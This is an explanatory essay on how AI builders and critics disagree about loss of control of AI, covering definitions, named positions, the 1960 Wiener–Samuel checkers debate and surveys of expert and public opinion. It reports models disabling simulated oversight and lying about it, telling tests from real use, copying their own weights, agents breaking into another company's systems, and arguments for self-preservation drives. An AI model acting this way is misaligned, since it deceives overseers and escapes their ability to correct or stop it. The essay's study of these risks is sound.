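# How AI builders and outside critics disagree about losing control of AI

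## What is in dispute, and who is on which side

Since the early days of computing, people have argued about whether machines might act against their makers' wishes, and whether anyone could then stop them. The argument had few practical consequences until the 2020s, when companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind began to sell AI systems that hold conversations, write software and operate other programs with little supervision. Some of the people who build AI now count losing control of it among the gravest dangers humanity faces, while others think the fear is based on a mistake. People who study AI from outside the companies are divided too.

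AI builders and outside critics disagree about whether AI could escape human control, whether AI that improves AI would lead to runaway growth in capability, and what limits companies and governments should set. They also use the same words for different things, which causes a fair amount of the disagreement.

### The terms

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human direction and people have no clear way to regain it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly this definition, adding that regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". So does *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with contributors from AI companies, universities and governments. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the United Nations' Independent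 International Scientific Panel on AI, requires only that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. People can therefore agree on the facts of an incident but disagree about whether it was loss of control. For example, if an AI system slipped its restrictions for a weekend before engineers noticed and shut it down, that could count under the UN definition, at least while it lasted, but would not count under the other two.

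*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that much of the literature never defines "control", and argues that enough disruption could cause humans to lose control without any AI gaining it. Bengio and colleagues also distinguish passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control, from the active form, in which a system evades or resists the people in charge of it. The public dispute is mostly about the active form.

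An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps with tools, such as writing and running code. A chatbot produces text for a person, who decides what to do with it, but an agent can act on its own output, so its mistakes can affect other computers before anyone has read them.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. This is hard because developers train modern systems on examples and feedback instead of writing the goals in directly, and the training can teach goals they didn't intend. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, without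 making the answers more correct.

Control work is research and engineering that aims to keep AI systems within set limits even if their alignment is imperfect. Engineers may confine an agent to a sealed-off computer, restrict its permissions, or have a second system watch what it does. *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) makes roughly the same distinction, using alignment for work that shapes the system and control for monitoring it afterwards and intervening where necessary.

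A guardrail is any limit people set to keep AI safe. Developers can build one into a system, a company can adopt one as policy, and a legislature can require one. The term covers both a model's trained refusal to help make a biological weapon and a law that requires companies to test for such refusals, so two people who favour guardrails may want very different things.

Recursive self-improvement means AI helping to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI. The term implies no particular speed, since each round could bring a larger or smaller gain than the last. A general-purpose technology is one that reshapes a whole economy, as steam power and electricity did. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who popularized the term in the 1990s, gave it three characteristics: many industries use the technology, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions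 in the industries that adopt it. ("General-purpose AI" means only a model that can do many kinds of task, whether or not it has changed any economy.) AI could fit both descriptions, but people who think of it mainly as recursive self-improvement tend to expect sudden change, while those who think of it as the next electricity tend to expect decades of adjustment.

### Possibility, likelihood and remedy

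People arguing about loss of control often mix three questions: whether it could happen, how likely it is and how soon, and what should be done about it now.

Bengio and colleagues name three conditions that would have to hold at the same time for humans to lose control of AI. AI systems would need the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment that gave them the access and opportunity. A sceptic has to reject only one of these. Some argue that AI will never acquire the capabilities, and others argue that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. Accepting that loss of control is possible commits a person to little, since a large asteroid strike is also possible.

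People disagree far more about likelihood and timing. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, an Associated Press overview, found no consensus on how probable the various catastrophes are and no widely accepted estimate of when any might come. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who announced in September 2026 that he was resigning from Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at 10%. That figure is one informed person's degree of belief, since nobody forecasting human extinction has data comparable to the many past fires an insurer can use to estimate the chance of a house fire. It also covers extinction from AI by any route, including deliberate misuse, so it is not an estimate of the risk from loss of control alone.

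The choice of remedy does not follow from the answers to the other two questions, as the case of Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, shows. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argued that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on. By September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he was asking for a slower pace. He regarded loss of control as a real risk throughout, but he changed his view of how fast AI was advancing and what the industry should do about it.

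Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) hold the opposite combination of views. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, they reject talk of loss of control as a distraction from the conduct of companies and regard the catastrophic scenarios as scientifically contested, but they still want firm action, through legal liability for the companies. They argue that liability already gives governments grounds to act without settling whether AI might end civilisation. The UN panel, in a passage they quote, accepts liability as an established tool but sees difficulties in applying it to advanced AI: proving causation, deciding what counts as reasonable care, and covering losses too large for a single firm. Liability works best for harms that a company can survive and pay for, so how far a person can rely on it depends partly on how bad they think the worst case is.

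The two sides agree more on remedies than their rhetoric suggests. Casper and Mindermann, two of the lead writers of the 2026 Singapore Consensus, treat AI behaviour that undermines control as an early warning of worse problems. They also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability. Tucker and colleagues could agree with that last point.

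### Builders and outsiders

Builders design or train AI systems, or run organisations that do. Outside critics assess AI or its makers but do not work on frontier models (the most capable models at a given time). They may think the risk is overstated or understated. In the table, "concerned" people consider loss of control a serious danger and "sceptical" people do not. There are prominent builders and prominent outside critics in both groups.

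| | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| **Builder** | Dario Amodei, Anthropic: the danger is serious but manageable, if developers slow down enough for safety work to keep up. | Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta: today's language models are a poor route to human-level intelligence, and engineers can design later systems to stay within limits. |
| **Outside critic** | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Machine Intelligence Research Institute: superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, so nobody should build it. | Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton: AI is a normal technology that will spread slowly enough for people and institutions to keep control. |

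LeCun helped invent the neural networks on which current AI rests, led research at Meta for more than a decade and then founded his own company. He expects machines to surpass human intelligence eventually, but sees no reason why a clever machine should want power unless somebody builds it that way. He proposes systems whose designers fix their objectives and safety limits in advance. Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how to do this. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that developers grow their systems through training and cannot choose what the systems end up wanting, and that there would be no second attempt against a superior intelligence.

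In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect powerful AI methods to take decades to spread through the economy, including hospitals, firms and public offices. They think familiar tools such as audits, monitoring and restricted access can provide much of the control needed in the meantime. They count electricity as a normal technology too, so "normal" does not mean trivial. They oppose drastic measures against a hypothetical superintelligence and prefer to make society better able to absorb many kinds of failure.

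This table has AI builders and outside critics in both columns, so the popular picture of engineers against alarmists fits only half of it. Amodei builds the systems and asks for a slower pace, while Narayanan and Kapoor build no frontier models and doubt the alarm. People in the same column can also disagree sharply. Amodei runs a company that makes frontier models, and Yudkowsky, who shares his column, wants such companies to stop. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that AI is a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. Yudkowsky would reply that no lab can yet train models carefully enough, or see inside them well enough, for a willingness to hold them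 back to save anyone.

Some people don't fit neatly into the grid. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton for their work on neural networks, now leads a non-profit laboratory that tries to design safer kinds of AI. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. By the definitions above he counts as an outside critic, even though he has engineering experience. He shares Amodei's worry but blames the AI industry. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, in September 2026, he accused the leading companies of admitting that their products pose catastrophic risks while offering no convincing technical solutions.

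Asking who profits does not help much either. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's warnings have brought accusations of hype and of trying to capture regulators. Tucker and colleagues make a similar charge against the whole industry, arguing that frightening stories about a product also advertise its power. But builders who play down the danger have a commercial interest too, and critics can build careers on either position. These motives are a reason to check a claim, but they cannot show that it is false.

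The line between builders and outsiders does matter for access to evidence. Developers know how they trained a model, what went wrong along the way and how it performed in internal tests, and Bengio and colleagues note that much of this never becomes public. An outside critic may be judging an older model from the company's own account of it. Developers also have a stake in what outsiders get to see.

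### The extinction statement of 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatures were the clearest early sign that concern had reached the builders. Veiga counts more than 350 researchers and technology executives who signed, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Hinton, Bengio and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also signed, but LeCun did not.

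People have since cited the statement in support of claims it doesn't make. Signers agreed that extinction from AI is possible enough to deserve serious effort. The statement includes no probability, date, or call for a law or pause, and it doesn't specify whether the danger would come from a system that escapes control or from people who misuse one. That breadth helps explain how the heads of rival laboratories could sign the same text as some of their critics and then go on building AI. The statement is strong evidence of who was worried in 2023, but it shows very little about what the signers wanted anyone to do.

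### The assessment of February 2026

The *International AI Safety Report* is the fullest attempt at a common account. Governments initiated it at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. Hinton and Narayanan served as senior advisers and Kapoor belonged to the writing group, so people on both sides of the dispute contributed, though the text does not necessarily represent the view of any one of them.

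Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. These signs came largely from laboratories. Models that researchers had told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. Some models could tell a test from real use, which makes tests of their behaviour harder to trust. In one study, a model copied to a new server what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the learned numbers that make up a model).

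But agents lost track of long tasks and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. In software, they could reliably finish some jobs that would take a human programmer about half an hour, although the length of task they could manage had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. They could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power, which a system trying to copy itself across the internet would probably have to do. Loss of control would require several such abilities to work together for a long time outside the laboratory, and Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems they reviewed could not do this.

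The International AI Safety Report takes no position on how likely loss of control is. It calls the risk's likelihood, nature and timing "unusually ambiguous", and attributes the disagreement among experts to different expectations about what future AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave, and where people will deploy it. Governments therefore face what the report calls an evidence dilemma, because acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave society exposed.

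All of this predates the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during testing, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own. The February judgement described warning signs as confined mostly to laboratories. That is no longer accurate, since the agents compromised real systems and, according to the UN panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, no human directed the individual steps. The judgement's refusal to put a number on the risk has held up better. The UN panel had the new evidence and still gave no estimate of the probability or timing of a severe loss of control, while warning that stopping these agents did not show that people could stop more capable ones.

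## Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel, 1960: can a machine escape its maker's intentions?

The worry about losing control is about as old as the electronic computer. Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip human abilities and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Machines would not die, Turing reasoned, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. But he said little about how they would take control or whether anyone could stop them. (I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of his, added in 1965 that such machines would design still better ones.)

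In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener published a fuller argument in the journal *Science*. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, replied there four months later with a paper of the same title, subtitled "A Refutation". Both men drew on the same evidence, a checkers (draughts) program that Samuel had written and that had learned to beat him.

Wiener, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked on a new kind of anti-aircraft cannon during the Second World War. In *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, Bynum traces cybernetics to that project. Cybernetics is the study of systems that use information about their own results to correct what they do next, as a thermostat does. After the war, Wiener decided he had a duty to warn the public about where such technology might lead.

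Samuel worked on vacuum tubes and radar at Bell Laboratories before joining IBM in 1949. *Arthur Samuel* (McCarthy and Feigenbaum, 1990) reports that IBM's president correctly predicted that a demonstration of the checkers program would raise the company's share price by 15 points. Samuel was therefore a sceptical builder and Wiener a concerned outside critic, which does fit the popular picture of an engineer against an alarmist.

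### How the checkers program learned

Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, described a program that looked a few moves ahead, gave each position it could reach a score, and chose its move on the assumption that the opponent would always make the most damaging reply. The score was a weighted sum:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆

Each *f* measured one feature of the board, such as control of the centre, and each *w* set how much that feature counted. Samuel supplied a list of 38 features, of which the program used 16 at a time. He left the program to find the weights, including whether a feature was good or bad for the player who had it. He fixed only one term, the advantage in pieces, because it defined the program's goal.

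After a move, the program compared its first score for a position with the score it got by looking further ahead. If the second score was higher, the first had been too low, so the program shifted weight towards the features that had counted in the position's favour. It also replaced the features that seemed least useful. One copy, Alpha, adjusted itself this way while playing a second copy, Beta, whose weights stayed fixed during each game. When Alpha won often enough, Beta was given Alpha's weights.

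A checkers program of this kind could learn to play better than the person who wrote it within 8 or 10 hours of machine time. That was a modest standard, since Samuel (1967), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, described the programmer as "not a very good checker player". In the early 1960s the program won a game against Robert Nealey, whom McCarthy and Feigenbaum call the Connecticut champion. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* says the fame of Samuel's work created a false impression that computers had solved checkers. In 1965 the world champion, W. F. Hellman, beat the program in all four games they played by mail, though the program drew a hurried game over the board.

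### Wiener's argument

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines that learn "escape from the completely effective control" of their maker. He rejected the common view that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in, which people took to mean that a machine must always remain open to human correction. His main evidence was Samuel's checkers program, which surprised its opponents with its tactics and had learned on its own how to weigh the features it was given. Samuel kept some control, since he could still switch the computer off, but he could no longer predict its moves.

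Wiener also warned that a machine can finish its task before people understand what it is doing, just as a car can hit a wall before the driver reacts. He allowed that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build, but understanding it could take them much longer than the machine needs to act. An off switch is not enough, because the operator also has to know when to use it. Wiener compared an operator without that knowledge to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has healthy muscles but cannot stand up for lack of signals about the position of his limbs. He also gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner could go bankrupt with a warehouse full of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

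Wiener argued that if people cannot step in once a machine has started, the purpose they put into it has to be the one they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". He illustrated this with "The Monkey's Paw", a story in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener also thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day decide when to launch weapons. Designers would have to train such a machine on war games, because fighting enough real wars for it to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the game's scoring rules differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine could win on points and sacrifice the nation.

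A machine can do this kind of harm without desires of its own. The bottle factory ruins its owner by following its instructions. Wiener blurred the point with some of his other illustrations. He included the genie in the *Arabian Nights* who has sworn to kill the fisherman who frees him among his tales of literal-minded magic, but that genie is hostile rather than literal-minded. He also compared intelligent machines to slaves, arguing that complete intelligence and complete obedience are incompatible, and that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman masters. But a slave has interests of his own before anyone gives him an order, and Wiener gave no reason to think that a machine would.

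### Samuel's reply

In passages reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and "does not possess a will", and that, apart from rare malfunctions, nothing comes out that people have not put in. In his view, any intentions a machine seems to have are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that the machine derives from them by rules the programmer specified. In checkers, winning would be the programmer's intention, and controlling the centre of the board could be a subsidiary one. He argued that anyone who disagrees must either believe in magic or hold that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

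Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In comments he wrote for the mathematician P. R. Masani about Wiener's work, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and judged his fears largely unjustified. Samuel had left IBM in 1966, so loyalty to a computer manufacturer is a poor explanation for his view.

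By 1981, computers had caused no catastrophe of the kind Wiener described. That record was reassuring about ordinary data processing, but it hardly tested his argument, which was about machines that learn. Few of the computers in use by then learned to any great extent, and Samuel had stopped active work on his checkers program about ten years earlier.

### Where Samuel's argument falls short

Samuel was right that whatever a computer does follows from its program and the data it receives, but that does not mean the programmer can foresee it. A person can write down the rule for multiplying two 100-digit numbers without knowing their product. Samuel offered a choice between magic and a machine that does only what its programmer intends, but Wiener was describing a third possibility, a wholly mechanical process whose results its maker cannot predict. Minsky (1961) combined these points in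 *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that a computer does only what it is told "in a sense", but that people can tell it to search for a solution they do not know themselves.

Samuel's own program is an example. In his first series of 28 test games, at least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point, and two of them returned to the top with their signs reversed, so the program now counted against a player what it had once counted in the player's favour. Samuel called the learning "quite erratic". The program became good at the middle of the game, but it never learned to open conventionally, and after all 28 games it still could not win a standard ending with two kings against one. Some of its weaknesses took years to discover. In *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), a draft epilogue to this work, Samuel recalled that players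 below master level had found ways to lead a later version into positions where it played very badly, and that he had not immediately seen how to fix it.

Samuel could have answered that all these surprises were about checkers. The program worked only towards a better game, and its subsidiary intentions stayed within the goal he had given it. That is a fair defence, but the program was safe largely because it could only report moves on a printer and a panel of lights.

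Samuel also treated a programmer's intentions and instructions as the same thing, although his 1959 paper contains several examples of the two differing. During part of his second series of tests, a programming error disabled the step in which Beta took over Alpha's weights. He also pointed out that reversing the sign of the piece advantage would make the program play "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose pieces, and that learning would then steadily improve its play at that game instead of ordinary checkers.

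A footnote describes a problem even closer to Wiener's worry. The program learned by making its first score for a position agree with its later one. It could have made the scores agree perfectly by counting the squares on the board, a number that never changes, but it would have learned nothing about checkers. Samuel prevented this by forcing the program to include the piece advantage in its score. The machine does not malfunction in any of these cases, so Samuel's exception for malfunctions does not cover them. Training on human feedback can go wrong in the same way today.

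Samuel needed another premise to get from "machines have no will" to "machines are no threat". He could have argued either that programmers can predict the subsidiary intentions their machines will form, or that they can keep those intentions within safe bounds and correct mistakes in time even without predicting them. He could do the second with his checkers program, because he had chosen every feature himself and could see what the program was weighing, and he could restore an earlier state by hand if the learning went wrong. But he did not show that builders of other machines could do the same.

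The premise has since become harder to defend, because AI developed from an approach that Samuel had set aside. In 1959 he distinguished two ways to make a machine learn. The first was to train a randomly connected network by reward and punishment, which he thought was a long way from practical use. He preferred the second, which was to build a highly organised system that could learn only certain specific things. Today's leading models descend from the networks. Their developers write the training procedure, but they do not draw up a list of features, as Samuel did with his 38, and they cannot simply read off what the system has learned. The output is still only what the program and the data produce, but knowing this now helps developers much less in predicting what the system will do. People still argue about whether the aims of such systems come from design or emerge in training.

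### Where Wiener's argument falls short

Wiener established that a machine can surprise its maker, and he made a good case that people can give a machine the wrong purpose. But most surprises are harmless. The checkers program was useful because of its unexpected moves, and the bottle factory bankrupts one owner. His only catastrophic example is the machine that launches weapons, and the disaster is that large because people chose to connect a program to an arsenal, which they could decide not to do. Of the three conditions for loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report*, Wiener discussed propensity and assumed the opportunity.

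Wiener also did not show that people would be unable to correct the error. His conclusion applies to machines "with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere", and whether we can interfere with a machine depends partly on its design. A fuse, for example, cuts off a current faster than any person could, and nobody has to understand the fault first. The bottle factory could have had a rule that stopped production when the warehouse was full. Wiener also expected the human brain to stay ahead of machines at some level of reasoning for a long time, which would give people an advantage over a machine that went wrong.

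The best defense of Wiener is that safeguards have the same problem as purposes, because someone has to think of the full warehouse in advance. The failures that matter most may be the ones nobody thought of. This is a serious point, but it doesn't show that people would lose control. If a safeguard fails, they can usually stop the machine, repair it and do better next time, as Samuel did after his first 28 games. Wiener would have needed to show either that the first failure could be too large to recover from, or that the machine would work against the repair.

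He had no argument for the second beyond the comparison with slaves. Later writers supplied one that doesn't require the machine to have a will in Samuel's sense. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a sufficiently capable system with almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not achieve the goal afterwards. Staying switched on would then be one of Samuel's subsidiary intentions, derived by the machine from its programmer's purpose even though the programmer never asked for it. The checkers program could not have formed such an intention, because it had no information about anything beyond the board.

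## What surveys of AI researchers, other experts and the public show

The exchange between Wiener and Samuel doesn't show how many of their colleagues agreed with either. Researchers have since surveyed thousands of people who work on AI, as well as specialists in AI risk and the general public. Some of the results seem to contradict each other because they come from different questions. In one survey, the median AI researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something comparably bad, at 5%. In another, only 3% of AI researchers named that kind of outcome as their greatest worry.

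### The 2023 survey of AI authors

AI Impacts, a research organisation, ran its third survey of AI researchers in 2023. It invited about 20,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences and in journals, and 2,778 took part. One question was how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 answers, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

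The mean is so much higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers. If nine people say 5% and one says 95%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14%. Newspapers reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. This hid the spread of answers and left out the word "disempowerment", which would also include a world where people survive but permanently lose their say over the future. The question set no date. It also named no cause, so the answers are not only about loss of control.

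AI Impacts tried other wordings. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a mean estimate of 14.4% for the chance of extinction within 100 years. When asked to assume that someone had developed AI able to outperform humans at every task, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

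Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the AI Impacts survey questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many questions were written from the viewpoint of people already worried about extinction, and that some required respondents to assume machines that may never exist. He thought almost any answer to the latter could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, did take part and regretted it, because the survey included questions about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face complained that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Other critics pointed to its funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement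 that treats AI as a possible threat to human existence.

Katja Grace, who led the research, replied that it matters whether most AI researchers take the risk seriously, and that at least one survey should ask them. She pointed out that she had published a detailed case against expecting AI to cause extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people assumed. Her team had also invited more people and included more conferences in response to complaints that its earlier samples were too small.

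Dietterich's objection about assumptions weakens the 38% figure more than the 5% median. Respondents did not have to assume human-level AI to answer the question behind the median, so those who thought it impossible could answer 0%. Van Erven's objection applies to both figures. Grace gave a good reason for asking the question but had no answer to Dietterich's further point that few respondents would have done a careful risk analysis before answering. The 5% median is therefore useful as a measure of opinion among AI authors in 2023, but much less useful as an estimate of the danger.

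In November 2026 Kauk put the same question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk doubts that these are independent judgements, because the training data probably included published polls of experts. Anyone who asks a chatbot about the risk may therefore get the impression of a consensus that researchers do not share.

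### Probabilities and worries

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a team at University College London (UCL) surveyed researchers who had published AI papers. The team invited 99,516 of them in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. The survey included the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 people answered. The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three categories to each answer.

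No single worry dominated. The most common was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk, the category for replies such as "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction", accounted for 3.4%, the source of the widely quoted 3%.

The 3% figure leaves out some people who were worried about control. Another 4.0% fell into a separate category for alignment and control, including someone who feared that AI would make high-stakes decisions without anyone knowing whether it was aligned. Karanam cautions in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% is not the full story, for this reason among others. Together the two categories come to about 7%, or slightly less if some replies fell into both, which would make worry about control roughly as common as worry about jobs.

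The 5% probability and the 3% share of worries come from different questions. A researcher might see a 5% chance that AI will eventually cause human extinction and be certain that people already use it to spread false news. She would give AI Impacts a probability of 5%, but if the UCL team asked what worries her most, she might well write "misinformation". If every AI researcher answered this way, the first survey would have a median of 5% and the second would find nobody most worried about extinction. Conversely, someone who puts extinction at 1% may still worry about it more than anything else, because nobody could undo it.

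O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. Their data support only the weaker claim that most researchers did not put existential risk first in the summer of 2024. Of the same respondents, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most mental work, is inevitable. The replies also predate the incidents of 2026.

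*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The 272 participants came from universities, companies, governments and civil society, and the three rounds ran from September to November 2025. For each of 24 risks, experts in that area divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

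On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance each of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments carried on as they were. The figure was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and about 17% for misaligned AI. With practical, affordable precautions, these estimates fell to 12% and 9%.

Saeri and colleagues also asked everyone to pick the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, at 26.8%, and 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the concerns but only twentieth in expected severity. This may be partly because the experts rated severity only in their own areas but chose concerns from the whole list.

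The rise from 5% in 2023 to 21.5% does not show that experts had become four times as worried, because the two figures measure different outcomes. A software failure that closed banks and airports for weeks could cost $100 billion without killing anyone. The panel also consisted of people who work on AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be more concerned than other experts. They add that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do.

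### What the public thinks

The public is less enthusiastic about AI than the people who develop it. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 9% of AI researchers thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a 2023 government survey. In the United States, a 2025 Pew Research Center comparison that included 1,013 AI experts also found them more optimistic than the public, although both groups wanted more regulation.

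About half of American adults are more concerned than excited about AI, according to Park's (2026) report for Pew, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. TechSpot's *Pew survey* gives the figure as 52%. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026 and found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast in the United States, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Democrats (76%) were more likely than Republicans (54%) to think it was developing too fast.

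*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 also considered it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. People can hold this view without expecting to lose control of AI, and nearly as many gave the same priority to protecting workers. The Pew question is even broader, since someone who fears only for their job would count as concerned.

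*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Many people therefore take a threat to human survival seriously but worry more about what other people will do with AI.

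### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Few of these surveys show why people disagree. Severin Field looked for reasons in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) by asking experts what they believed about AI and testing how well they knew the arguments for concern. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% were safety researchers, mostly from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the study.

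Field found that 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the paper's summary has 78%). 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both statements. A person can consistently think a danger is exaggerated and still want specialists to work on it.

The answers tended to fall into two clusters. People with the "controllable tool" view thought future AIs would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn off a badly behaved system, and that talk of catastrophe was overblown. Those with the "uncontrollable agent" view expected advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and wanted researchers to worry about catastrophe. The clusters resemble the positions of Samuel and Wiener, though an individual could hold some beliefs from each.

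The groups' average answers, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), show where they differed most:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
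| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers were only slightly more likely than the other respondents to expect a drive towards self-preservation, but they were far more doubtful that people could always turn the system off. The sample included so few safety researchers that the exact averages mean little, but the difference over turning the system off is large. This suggests that the groups disagree less about what drives advanced AI will have than about whether people could still stop it. The exchange between Wiener and Samuel also left the question of stopping it unresolved.

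Field also asked how well people knew certain terms, including instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims because those aims help with almost anything. For example, a system that runs a factory and one that proves theorems could both use more computing power. Omohundro's argument about the off switch is an early version of this idea. It concerns what a capable system would have reason to do, so it does not establish that any particular system will do it.

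According to the paper's summary, only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but the detailed results show that 21% is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well. About 16% knew a little, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. Specialists often have such gaps, and 43% were just as unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, a basic concept in machine learning theory. Some experts also held the idea without knowing its name, since 51% expected self-preservation drives to emerge.

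### Why the groups differ

The first possible explanation is that people choose work that suits their views. Someone who fears AI may become a safety researcher, while someone who finds the fear silly probably won't. But years of safety research could also make a person more worried. These surveys cannot separate the two effects because the respondents had already chosen their careers. To do that, researchers would have to follow the same people from before their first job.

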